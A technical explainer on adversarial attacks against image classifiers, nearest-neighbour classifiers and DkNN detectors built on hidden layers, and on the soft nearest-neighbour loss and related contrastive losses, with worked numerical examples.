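# Soft nearest-neighbour losses and the robustness of nearest-neighbour classifiers and detectors

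## Adversarial examples and nearest-neighbour search in a network's hidden layers

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an input by finding the most similar stored training examples and taking a vote among their labels. Raw pixels are a poor basis for judging similarity, so later versions run each image through a trained neural network and compare the activations in one of its hidden layers. Security researchers became interested in this method because the neighbours can be used to check the network's label. If a network labels a picture "gibbon" but the nearest training images are mostly pandas, something is probably wrong. A soft nearest-neighbour loss is a training objective that changes which images are near each other in the hidden layers. It is meant to make the vote, or a detector based on it, harder to fool.

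### Adversarial examples

The usual illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original photograph correctly. Adding a faint pattern computed from the network itself changed the label to "gibbon", though a person sees the same panda in both pictures. The pattern changed no colour value by more than 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the two pictures.

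Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had already named such inputs adversarial examples and shown that ordinary noise does far less harm. Random noise that made handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while perturbations about a sixteenth of that size, found by optimisation, caused all of them to be misclassified. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the difference with a short calculation. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average magnitude $m$. If every pixel shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. Each pixel changes by only $\epsilon$, but the effect on the sum grows with the number of pixels, and images have thousands. Random shifts have a much smaller effect because they mostly cancel.

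The weakness has outlasted a decade of work on defences, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) suggests.

A robustness figure is meaningful only with a stated limit on the perturbation. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a common limit is 8/255 in the maximum norm, which lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 steps. A Euclidean limit instead caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few values or spread it over many. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A Euclidean limit of 0.5 lets an attacker change one value by half its range, or all of them by about 2.3/255. Changing all of them by 8/255 requires a Euclidean limit of about 1.74.

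Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, with a stated limit on the size of the change to each image. It is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against all attacks within that limit, since a better attack might succeed where this one failed.

### The attacks behind the figures

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel value, how fast the model's error would rise if that value increased. Goodfellow and colleagues made their panda with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses the gradient once:

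$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss. FGSM changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that FGSM was designed for speed and should not be expected to find the smallest successful change.

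The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips the total change to keep it within the limit. According to Papernot and Frosst in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, projected gradient descent (PGD) differs only in starting from a random point inside the permitted region. Running PGD from several starting points makes it stronger.

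The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) searches, without a fixed limit, for the smallest Euclidean change that alters the label. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty based on the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes. Some later papers use PGD to minimise only that penalty under a fixed limit, so "CW" in a table of results can refer to either attack.

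All of these attacks need settings, such as the step size and the number of steps, and a poor choice makes the defence look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to remove the choice. It runs four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack called FAB that looks for minimal perturbations, and Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published models that had no random components and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them, and one defence on handwritten digits went from a reported 64.25% to zero. AutoAttack then became the standard test.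 *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that by 2022 the public leaderboard RobustBench used it to rank more than 120 defences.

### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best is also the most direct one: attack the model during training and teach it the right answers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

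$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is an attack that searches for the permitted perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum trains the network on the perturbed inputs. In practice, each training iteration perturbs a batch of images with a few steps of PGD against the current weights (seven steps for CIFAR-10), then updates the weights using the perturbed images in place of the clean ones, with the labels unchanged.

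Adversarial training depends heavily on the strength of its inner attack. Earlier versions used FGSM, and Mądry and colleagues found that with larger perturbation limits a network can overfit to the narrow set of perturbations FGSM produces and remain defenceless against PGD. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with PGD at a limit of 8/255, correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD, so testing it only with FGSM would make it look about ten points more robust. PGD training also lowered accuracy on clean images, from the 95.2% that the same design reached with ordinary training.

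These numbers are old, and later variants improved on them, but they are still the right comparison for any method that rearranges hidden layers. Under an attack of the same strength, such a method ought to be more robust than adversarial training, or add robustness when combined with it.

### Looking up neighbours in a hidden layer

A deep network is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer turns the image into a vector of activations, the second turns that vector into another, and so on until the last layer produces one score per class. The vector at a given layer is called the image's representation, or features, at that layer. Early layers of an image classifier typically respond to simple shapes and colours, and later ones to combinations of these that correspond to parts of objects.

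Any of these vectors can serve as the basis for a search. A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier on a hidden layer works like this:

1. Train the network in the usual way, then freeze its weights.
2. Run every training image through it and store the chosen layer's vector along with the image's label.
3. Run the new image through the same network and take its vector at the same layer.
4. Compute the distance from that vector to each stored one and keep the k closest.
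5. Output the most common label among those k.

The search usually uses Euclidean distance and sometimes cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the vectors. If all vectors have length one, both distances rank the neighbours in the same order.

On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, found that kNN was more accurate when it searched across a small network's layers (98.83%) than when it searched raw pixels (95.74%). The network's own output scored 99.24%, so accuracy on clean images gives little reason to use kNN. Its appeal is that each prediction comes with the training examples that support it.

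People often treat the distance between a network's features for two images as a proxy for how different the images look. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out early that adversarial examples break this assumption, because two images that nobody can tell apart may land in regions that belong to different classes. A nearest-neighbour search in the last hidden layer has the same problem. For example, if the perturbation has already moved an image's features into a region of gibbons, its nearest neighbours will be gibbons.

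### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and credibility

Papernot and McDaniel (2018) tried to avoid this problem with *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (DkNN), which searches every layer. They reasoned that a small perturbation grows as it passes through the network, so an attacked image should lie among images of its true class in the early layers and drift towards the wrong class later. Sitawarin and Wagner illustrate this with a handwritten six, looking at its five nearest neighbours in each of four layers. All 20 neighbours of the clean image are sixes. For attacked versions that DkNN labels "five", the neighbours are still mostly sixes in the first layer, but nearly all are fives in the last. DkNN measures this disagreement by counting, for each candidate label, the neighbours across all layers that carry a different label. This count is called the label's nonconformity.

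A raw count is hard to interpret, so DkNN compares it with the counts for a calibration set of held-out images whose labels are known. Suppose there are 750 of these. The clean six has nonconformity 0 for the label "six", every calibration image scores at least that, and the prediction gets a credibility of 750/750, or 1. Now suppose the attacked version has 0, 2, 4 and 5 fives among its neighbours in the four layers, with sixes making up the rest. The label "five" has nonconformity 5 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 9 and "six" has 11, so DkNN outputs "five". If only 30 calibration images score 9 or more, the credibility is 30/750, or 0.04. The answer is wrong, but it comes with a warning. (Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer, which makes the counts much less jumpy than in this toy case.)

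That example shows the difference between two goals that papers in this area sometimes conflate. One is to classify the attacked image correctly, and the other is to detect it so that the system can refuse to answer or pass the image to a person. DkNN is much better suited to detection. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, BIM cut the plain network's accuracy to 4.7%. DkNN's accuracy on the same attacked images was 17.9%, which is still a failure, but most of its wrong answers had low credibility. Papernot and Frosst state explicitly that the underlying network is unchanged and that they do not claim to have made it robust.

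An attacker can fool a classifier by causing a wrong label, but to get past a detector, that label must also have enough credibility to clear the defender's threshold. Defenders who set a strict threshold reject some legitimate images too. A result on fooling classifiers therefore doesn't establish the same result on evading detectors, or the reverse.

### Why a weak attack makes neighbours look robust

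Under CW, DkNN did much better on the same house numbers, with 80.5% correct against the plain network's 4.7%. CW searched for the smallest change that would flip the network's own output, without taking neighbours into account, so this result doesn't show that DkNN resists a strong attack. Papernot and McDaniel observed that fewer of the neighbours of CW images matched the network's wrong answer, roughly as one would expect from an attack that stops as soon as the final label flips.

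Attacking the nearest-neighbour vote directly with gradient descent is difficult because the vote's gradient is almost always zero. A tiny change to the image usually leaves its k nearest neighbours the same, so the output stays constant. A slightly larger change replaces one neighbour with another, and at that point the vote may jump and no gradient exists. A gradient-based attack therefore stalls even when a very small change to the image would alter the vote.

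This is a case of gradient masking, where a model looks robust because its gradients mislead the attack, even though small perturbations can still fool it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on some form of gradient masking. It broke six of these completely and one partly. Adversarial training was among the approaches that did not depend on gradient masking. The paper also lists warning signs to look for in published results: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, random search finds adversarial examples that gradient methods miss, or the attack still fails on some images when the limit is large enough to permit any change.

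The remedy is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Against a neighbour vote, the attacker can replace the hard cut-off between "among the k nearest" and "not among them" with a smooth curve, follow its gradient, and then check the result against the real vote. Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN with a different adaptive attack, which pushed an image's first-layer representation towards that of a chosen image from another class. With a limit of 0.3 in the maximum norm, it succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST digits, whereas Sitawarin and Wagner's smooth substitute reduced accuracy on MNIST to zero at the same limit. Papernot and Frosst replied that many of the resulting images had low credibility, and that an attack on DkNN should count only if it also passes the credibility check. This is a fair objection when DkNN is used as a detector, but the vote alone still fails as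 a classifier. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, a follow-up by Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), tested three neighbour-based defences and concluded that each could "appear falsely robust" under a weaker attack.

### Can training arrange the neighbours?

None of these neighbour searches used features trained for the purpose. Ordinary training rewards a network for giving the right class the highest score, but does not directly control which images are close together in the hidden layers. If the neighbours' labels determine the output, it makes sense to ask whether training can arrange the neighbours so that an attacker has to change an image more before enough of them belong to the wrong class, or before they agree well enough to look credible.

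Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, used their loss to mix the classes together in the hidden layers, and reported that DkNN's estimates of uncertainty improved. The more obvious approach would have been to pack each class tightly together and keep it far from the others.

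## How the soft nearest-neighbour loss works

Separating or mixing the classes in a layer requires a measure of how mixed they are that gradient descent can change. The error rate of a kNN vote is unsuitable because its gradient is almost always zero. The soft nearest-neighbour loss is instead based on picking one neighbour at random for each point, with closer neighbours more likely to be picked. The loss is low when the picked neighbour is likely to have the same class as the point. These probabilities change smoothly as the points move, so gradient descent can optimise the loss.

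### From a linear map to the hidden layers

The random choice of neighbour comes from *Neighbourhood Components Analysis*, a 2004 paper by Goldberger, Roweis and colleagues on better distances for kNN. They multiplied every input by a matrix $A$, measured Euclidean distances between the results, and adjusted $A$ to maximise the expected number of training points whose randomly chosen neighbour has the same class. They also tried maximising the sum of the log probabilities, which is equivalent to maximising the probability that all points get a neighbour of their own class. The two objectives did about equally well on their small datasets.

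A matrix can only stretch, rotate and flatten the data, so Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2007), in *Learning a Nonlinear Embedding by Preserving Class Neighbourhood Structure*, replaced it with a deep network that turned each MNIST digit into 30 numbers. They trained the network layer by layer without labels, then fine-tuned it to maximise the sum, over all points, of the probability that a point picks a neighbour of its own class. A nearest-neighbour vote on the 30 numbers had an error rate of 1.00% to 1.08%, depending on $k$, compared with the 1.4% they cite for a support vector machine and 1.6% for a network trained by ordinary backpropagation from random weights. Summing the logs of the probabilities instead did slightly worse, and they suspected that this penalises points with no neighbour of their own class nearby too heavily.

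Frosst and colleagues nevertheless built on the log version in 2019. They added a temperature, and they applied the loss to the hidden layers of a classifier alongside its usual training objective, where the earlier papers had used it only on the final output. They also used it purely as a measuring instrument, to follow how mixed the classes were in each layer as training went on. (Hinton is an author of all three papers.)

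### The formula

For a batch of $b$ points with representations $x_i$ and classes $y_i$, the loss at temperature $T$ is

$$\ell(x, y, T) = -\frac{1}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \log \frac{\sum_{j \ne i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / T}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / T}}$$

The exponential turns the squared distance between two points into a weight, which is 1 at distance zero, about 0.37 at a distance of $\sqrt{T}$ and about 0.02 at twice that. For each point $i$, the denominator adds up the weights of all the other points in the batch, and the numerator includes only those of the same class as $i$. Their ratio, $p_i$, is the probability of picking a point of that class if one of the other points is sampled in proportion to its weight. The loss is the average of $-\log p_i$ over the batch. This logarithmic term is zero when $p_i = 1$ and grows without limit as $p_i$ approaches zero.

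Four points on a line, at 0, 1, 3 and 4, can illustrate how the soft nearest-neighbour loss works. The labels AABB, in that order, keep the classes apart, while ABAB mixes them.

Under AABB with $T = 1$, the point at 1 has a classmate at 0 with weight $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$, and the two B points have weights $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$ and $e^{-9} \approx 0.0001$. So $p_i$ is about 0.952, and the point contributes 0.049 to the loss. The point at 0 is farther from the B points and contributes only 0.0003. The B points mirror the A points, so the average is about 0.025. Under ABAB, every point's classmate is 3 away and a point of the other class is 1 away, so each $p_i$ is about 0.0003 and the loss is about 8.02.

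| Labels | $T \to 0$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 10$ | $T \to \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | 0 | 0.025 | 0.65 | 1.10 |
| ABAB | no limit | 8.02 | 1.45 | 1.10 |

Both rows use the same positions, so their denominators are equal. Only the squared distance to the classmate differs, 1 against 9, so the two losses differ by exactly $8/T$. As $T$ grows, all the weights approach 1 and the positions no longer affect the loss. Each point then draws its one classmate with probability 1/3, which gives a loss of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. With ten equally common classes and a large batch, the loss at large $T$ is about $\log 10 \approx 2.30$.

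### Which neighbours pull and which push

Write $p_{ik}$ for the probability that point $i$ draws point $k$, and $q_{ij} = p_{ij}/p_i$ for the probability that it draws $j$ given that it draws a classmate. One point's contribution to the loss is the log of the total weight minus the log of the classmates' weight. Differentiating it with respect to $x_i$ gives

$$\nabla_{x_i} \ell_i = \frac{2}{T} \left( \sum_{k \ne i} p_{ik}\, x_k - \sum_{j:\, y_j = y_i} q_{ij}\, x_j \right)$$

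The terms in $x_i$ itself cancel because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. Now let $s_i$ be the average position of the classmates, weighted by $q_{ij}$, and let $o_i$ be the average position of the other classes' points, weighted in the same way. The sum over all neighbours equals $p_i s_i + (1 - p_i)\, o_i$, so a step of gradient descent moves the point in the direction

$$-\nabla_{x_i} \ell_i = \frac{2 (1 - p_i)}{T} \left( s_i - o_i \right)$$

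Points of the same class pull $x_i$ towards them, and points of other classes push it away. Within each group the weights favour the closest points, so a point much farther away than the others has almost no effect. The force is scaled by $1 - p_i$, the probability of drawing a neighbour of the wrong class, so a point that nearly always draws its own class hardly moves. Under AABB at $T = 1$, the force on the point at 1 is about 0.29, directed away from the Bs. Under ABAB, the force on the point at 0 is about 4, directed towards the other A at 3, even though a B lies in between. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, the point can move around the B. Each neighbour that exerts a force on $x_i$ also receives an equal and opposite force, because the loss depends only on differences between positions.

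The same algebra explains Salakhutdinov and Hinton's worry about the logarithm. The gradient of $p_i$ is $p_i$ times the gradient of $\log p_i$, so with their preferred objective, the plain sum of $p_i$, the force on the stranded point at 0 under ABAB would fall from 4 to about 0.001. The plain sum applies almost no force to such points, whereas the log version applies the most force to them, which helps if the point is a hard example but hurts if it is mislabelled.

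### Temperature and scale

Suppose a network multiplies all its activations in a layer by $c$. Every squared distance grows by $c^2$, so

$$\ell(cx, y, T) = \ell(x, y, T/c^2)$$

Scaling up the features has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Dividing the AABB positions by $\sqrt{10}$ raises the loss at $T = 1$ from 0.025 to 0.65, the value in the table for $T = 10$. But this rescaling doesn't change any point's nearest neighbour, or the result of a kNN vote for any $k$.

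A loss measured at a fixed $T$ can thus differ between two layers, or between two networks, only because one has larger activations. During training, a network whose layer already resembles AABB can also reduce the loss almost to zero by making its activations larger, without improving a neighbour-based classifier. Goldberger and colleagues noticed the effect of scale before anyone added a temperature, and considered it an advantage. Scaling up $A$ reduces the number of neighbours that influence each point, so their method in effect learned how many neighbours to use.

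The 2019 remedy was to take the minimum over all temperatures:

$$\ell'(x, y) = \min_T \, \ell(x, y, T)$$

(The paper's formula has "arg min", but its text shows that this should be the minimum value.) Rescaling the features only changes which temperature gives the minimum, so the exact minimum doesn't depend on scale. In practice, Frosst and colleagues started $T$ at a preset value and adjusted it by gradient descent each time they computed the loss. They found it more stable to learn $1/T$.

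The exact minimum over $T$ also has a drawback, as the table shows. It is 0 whenever each point's single nearest neighbour is a classmate, however small the margin. AABB is one such arrangement, and its loss approaches 0 as $T$ shrinks. For ABAB the minimum is $\log 3$, approached as $T$ grows, and no arrangement of these four labels can have a higher minimum. This ceiling is useful when training rewards a high loss, because at a fixed $T$ a network could raise the loss without limit by scaling up the activations of a layer in which the classes are mixed. A few gradient steps on $T$ will usually stop well short of both extremes, so the reported loss still depends somewhat on the starting value of $T$.

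Cosine distance removes the scale more directly, because it ignores vector length. Frosst and colleagues switched to it for the large layers of a ResNet, a common deep image classifier, to keep the calculation stable. A possible cause of the instability is that squared distances summed over thousands of activations can be so large that every exponential rounds to zero, leaving zero divided by zero.

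For vectors of length one, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so switching between them is equivalent to halving or doubling the temperature. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, which makes the temperature matter more. At $T = 1$, a point in the same direction as the query gets only about 7.4 times the weight of a point in the opposite direction, so the random choice of neighbour barely distinguishes near points from far ones.

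In *Improving Generalization via Scalable Neighborhood Component Analysis*, Wu, Efros and Yu (2018) used the log objective with cosine similarity on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With an 18-layer ResNet and 30 neighbours, their kNN classifier was right on 67.9% of test images at a temperature of 0.1, 70.6% at 0.05 and 70.3% at 0.03.

### One class, several clusters

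The loss can be low even when a class is split into separate clusters. For example, if class A has points at 0, 1, 20 and 21, and class B has points at 10, 11, 30 and 31, each class consists of two pairs with a pair from the other class between them. At $T = 1$ the loss is below $10^{-30}$, because every point is one step from a classmate and at least nine from any point of the other class. The gradient is also practically zero, so training on this loss wouldn't pull the two pairs of a class together.

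Frosst and colleagues showed the same thing in two dimensions. They sampled the points of each class from two separate Gaussians and moved them by gradient descent on the loss. The classes separated from each other, but each class remained in two clusters.

This differs from the usual way of training a classifier, in which the last layer stores one weight vector per class and training aligns all the examples of a class with it. Wu and colleagues point out that their objective needs no such prototype, since some examples of the same class can have a negligible probability as long as others are close. This suits classes with several natural forms, such as handwritten twos with and without a loop. In a more extreme case, Goldberger and colleagues built a dataset of five classes in concentric rings, with a third dimension of pure noise. Their method found the two-dimensional projection that showed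 the rings, although no straight line can separate one ring from the next.

*Introducing Graph Smoothness Loss for Training Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) uses a related loss that pushes different classes apart without pulling each class together. It sums $e^{-\alpha \|f(x) - f(x')\|}$ only over pairs of neighbouring examples from different classes. A network could lower this loss just by spreading all the points out, so the method fixes every output vector at length one. Pushing classes apart is apparently enough for a fairly accurate vote among neighbours. With ten neighbours, the error rate on CIFAR-10 was 5.48%, compared with 5.06% for the same network with ordinary training.

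### What a batch leaves out

Ideally, the loss would be computed over the whole training set, since that is where a kNN classifier will look for neighbours. But the network changes at every step, and recomputing the features of every training image each time would be far too slow. The loss is usually computed within a batch instead, which can work very badly when there are many classes.

Remove the point at 4 from the AABB example. The point at 3 has no classmate left, so its $p_i$ is zero and its loss is infinite. A program has to skip such points or add a small constant to the numerator. With $C$ equally common classes, a point in a random batch of $b$ has on average $(b-1)/C$ classmates and no classmate at all with probability $(1 - 1/C)^{b-1}$. For a batch of 128:

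| Classes | Average classmates | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.7 | about 1 in 650,000 |
| 100 | 1.27 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 88% |

The early experiments avoided this problem because they had ten classes. Salakhutdinov and Hinton used batches of 5,000, so each digit image shared its batch with about 500 others of the same class. Frosst and colleagues trained their smaller networks on batches of 256, which gave each image about 25.

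Even when every point has classmates, the batch estimate is biased. One point's loss is $\log(1 + D/S)$, where $S$ is the total weight of its classmates and $D$ that of the other classes. The loss is concave in $D$ and convex in $S$, so random error in $D$ tends to make the estimate too low, while random error in $S$ tends to make it too high. With many classes, classmates are the scarcer group, so the estimate is more likely to be too high. The gradient has a similar problem, which *Provable Stochastic Optimization for Global Contrastive Learning* (2022) analyses for SimCLR, a method that trains without labels and treats two altered copies of an image as each other's only classmates. The gradient divides by a sum over other images. A batch gives an unbiased estimate of that sum, but dividing by the estimate introduces bias.

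The bias shrinks slowly as the batch grows. *Mini-Batch Optimization of Contrastive Loss* (2023) cites a bound of order $1/\sqrt{B}$ on the gradient that remains at SimCLR's solution, where $B$ is the batch size, so halving the bound requires a batch four times as large. Small batches can also change the final arrangement of examples. According to a theorem in *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025), training on fixed small batches pushes unrelated examples farther apart than training on the full dataset would, and the effect grows as the batches shrink.

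*Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance-level Discrimination* (2018) gives the clearest figures for how much accuracy falls when the loss sums over a sample of the training images instead of all of them. It covers an extreme case, training on CIFAR-10 with every image as its own class and then testing a kNN classifier that used the real labels. Accuracy was 80.8% with the full sum, 80.4% with 4,096 sampled images, 78.4% with 512, 63.4% with ten and 42.5% with one. The sampled versions used an approximation that also changes the loss a little.

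Wu and colleagues avoided the choice by storing a feature vector for every training image and refreshing it each time the image came up in training. The stored vectors are slightly out of date, but a million of them, with 128 numbers each, take up only about half a gigabyte. With a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a vote among 30 neighbours classified 76.7% of test images correctly, against 75.1% when the features came from an ordinarily trained network. With a single neighbour the gap was larger, 74.3% against 71.4%. So training features with a nearest-neighbour loss helps a kNN classifier on clean images, even with 1,000 classes, provided that the loss compares each image with enough others.

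### The triplet loss

The triplet loss makes the same comparison with only two neighbours at a time. For a point $a$ (the anchor), one example $p$ of its class and one example $n$ of another, the version in *FaceNet* (2015), a face-recognition system, is

$$\ell_{\text{triplet}} = \max\left(0,\; \|x_a - x_p\|^2 - \|x_a - x_n\|^2 + \alpha \right)$$

The loss is zero once the classmate's squared distance from the anchor is smaller than the other example's by at least the margin $\alpha$. Under AABB, with the anchor at 1, the classmate at 0 and the B example at 3, the loss is $\max(0, 1 - 4 + \alpha)$, which is zero for any margin up to 3. Under ABAB, with the anchor at 0, the classmate at 3 and the B example at 1, the loss is $8 + \alpha$. This loss also depends on scale. A network could satisfy any fixed margin by enlarging its features, which FaceNet prevents by fixing their length at one.

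With one classmate at distance $d_p$ and one point from another class at distance $d_n$, the soft nearest-neighbour loss reduces to $\log(1 + e^{(d_p^2 - d_n^2)/T})$. Multiplied by $T$, this approaches $\max(0, d_p^2 - d_n^2)$ as $T$ shrinks, which is a triplet loss without a margin. In *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) also derive a margin, equal to twice their temperature, but the derivation is loose because it combines two approximations that hold under different conditions. One requires the classmate to be much closer than the point from another class, and the other requires the two to be about equally close.

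The triplet loss penalises scattered classes much more heavily than the soft nearest-neighbour loss does. FaceNet's stated aim is for every image of a person to be closer to all other images of that person than to any image of somebody else. In the example with A at 0, 1, 20 and 21, the triplet with the A at 1 as anchor, the A at 20 as positive and the B at 10 as negative has a loss of $361 - 81 + \alpha = 280 + \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the margin. The soft nearest-neighbour loss for the same arrangement is practically zero.

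How strongly triplet training pulls scattered classes together depends on which triplets it uses. Most random triplets already satisfy the margin and contribute no gradient, so FaceNet has to search for hard ones. The soft nearest-neighbour loss needs no such search, because it already gives more weight to points of other classes that are too close.

### The supervised contrastive loss

Khosla and colleagues returned to using every point in the batch. They scale each feature vector $z$ to length one and measure similarity by the inner product, divided by a temperature $\tau$. Let $P(i)$ be the set of point $i$'s classmates in the batch, and let

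$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{z_i \cdot z_k/\tau}}$$

They compared two ways of combining the classmates, with the sum either inside or outside the logarithm:

$$\ell^{\text{in}}_i = -\log \left( \frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{j \in P(i)} p_{ij} \right) \qquad\qquad \ell^{\text{out}}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{j \in P(i)} \log p_{ij}$$

For vectors of length one, the inside version equals the soft nearest-neighbour loss at $T = 2\tau$ plus $\log |P(i)|$, which doesn't affect the gradient. This follows because $z_i \cdot z_j = 1 - \|z_i - z_j\|^2/2$, and the constant cancels between numerator and denominator.

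Unlike with the inside version, a single distant point from the anchor's class can make the outside version large. *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues, 2022) explains that the inside version requires only one point from that class to be more similar to the anchor than every point from other classes. The outside version also requires all points from the anchor's class to be equally similar to the anchor, and this requirement alone would collapse the class to a point.

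The gradient shows how this happens. In the inside version, a classmate's pull has the coefficient $q_{ij}(1 - p_i)$, so it fades for distant classmates. In the outside version, the coefficient is $1/|P(i)| - p_{ij}$. For the A at 1 in the eight-point example, with ordinary distances and $T = 1$, this coefficient is about 1/3 for each of the far classmates at 20 and 21, so they pull. It is about −2/3 for the near classmate at 0, so that one pushes. The outside loss for the whole arrangement is about 266, while the inside loss without its constant is practically zero.

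On ImageNet, with a 50-layer ResNet, the outside version reached 78.7% accuracy and the inside version 67.4%, and "supervised contrastive loss" now usually means the outside one. Khosla and colleagues also favour the outside version because it is never smaller than the inside version. This follows from Jensen's inequality, but it is a weak reason to expect better training. The measured gap is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the inside version produces poor features for nearest-neighbour classification, because the test trained a linear classifier on the frozen features. A linear classifier benefits from having each class in one place, which a neighbour vote doesn't need. Wu and colleagues, using what is essentially the inside version with their store of features, got 76.7% from a neighbour vote on the same size of network. The two experiments differ in other ways, including temperature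 and image augmentation, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the loss itself.

A batch may contain few points of the same class, so Khosla and colleagues used batches of 6,144 images, about six per ImageNet class. They also included two altered copies of each image, which gives every point at least one other point of its class. A batch of 256 with a memory of 8,192 stored vectors gave slightly higher accuracy, at 79.1%.

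The loss acts on the output of a small extra network that is discarded after training. The classifier uses the layer before this network, so the loss shapes the neighbours there only indirectly, which matters for anyone who wants to search that layer's features.

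## Training hidden layers to mix the classes

Frosst and colleagues trained classifiers to give the right answer at the output while rewarding a high soft nearest-neighbour loss in every hidden layer, so that images of different classes stay close together until late in the network. They call such layers entangled, and layers in which each image lies closest to others of its own class disentangled. Minimising the loss in a hidden layer instead separates the classes, which seems the more obvious way to help a vote among neighbours.

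### The objective

Write $f^1, \dots, f^k$ for the outputs of the network's successive layers, with $f^k$ producing the class scores. The training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = \mathrm{CE}\left(f^k(x), y\right) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \ell'\left(f^i(x), y\right), \qquad \alpha < 0$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, which is low when the network gives the right class a high probability. The second term adds up the soft nearest-neighbour loss of the hidden layers. Because $\alpha$ is negative, gradient descent raises this loss. Each layer's loss is minimised over temperature so that enlarging the activations can't raise it without limit. The sum leaves out the class scores, which still have to separate the classes.

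The negative weight reverses the forces on each point, so nearby points of other classes attract it and nearby points of its own class repel it. An image surrounded by its own class still hardly moves, so the negative weight mostly increases existing overlap by making similar images with different labels more similar.

The two terms need not cancel out, because a layer can have thoroughly mixed neighbours and still contain enough information to tell the classes apart. Suppose a layer has two units and the batch has four images. The first unit records the thickness of the pen stroke, as 0 or 10. The second records the class, as 0 for A and 1 for B. Each class has one thin and one thick example. Every image's nearest neighbour is the image of the other class with the same thickness, at a distance of 1, while the other image of its own class is 10 away. The loss at the best temperature is $\log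 3$, the highest possible for two classes of two images. A classifier that uses only the second unit still classifies every image correctly.

In the same example, this might be dangerous because later layers must amplify a small difference in the second unit, and they would also amplify any perturbation of it.

### Features shared between classes

Frosst and colleagues argue that packing each class into its own cluster can harm both generalisation and robustness. The network gives an image inside a cluster that cluster's label, but it may behave inconsistently on an image outside all the clusters. If hidden layers instead group images by properties that several classes share, later layers can combine those properties into a label. For instance, handwritten 0s, 6s, 8s and 9s can all contain a closed loop, so a layer that detects loops will put some of these digits near one another.

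Papernot and Frosst propose two reasons why DkNN gives better uncertainty estimates on entangled networks. Entangling should make the classes spread out and overlap in the ambiguous regions between dense clusters, so that an ambiguous image gets neighbours with conflicting labels. They also expect an image unlike the training data to lie far from all of it, because it has none of the features that the classes use.

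Other training methods also combine opposed objectives. Frosst and colleagues compare their reward to label smoothing, which trains a network to be confident, but not too confident, in the right answer, and to dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that each one learns to be useful without the others.

### What ordinary training does to each layer

The idea came from observing networks trained without this reward. Frosst and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy alone and used the soft nearest-neighbour loss to measure entanglement in each layer of its last block, a group of consecutive layers. Entanglement fell sharply in every layer at first, then rose again in all but the block's output layer, where it kept falling until the end of training. Frosst and colleagues interpret the rise as a shift in the earlier layers from class-specific features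 to ones that several classes use. The output layer can't make this shift because a single linear step must turn its features into class scores.

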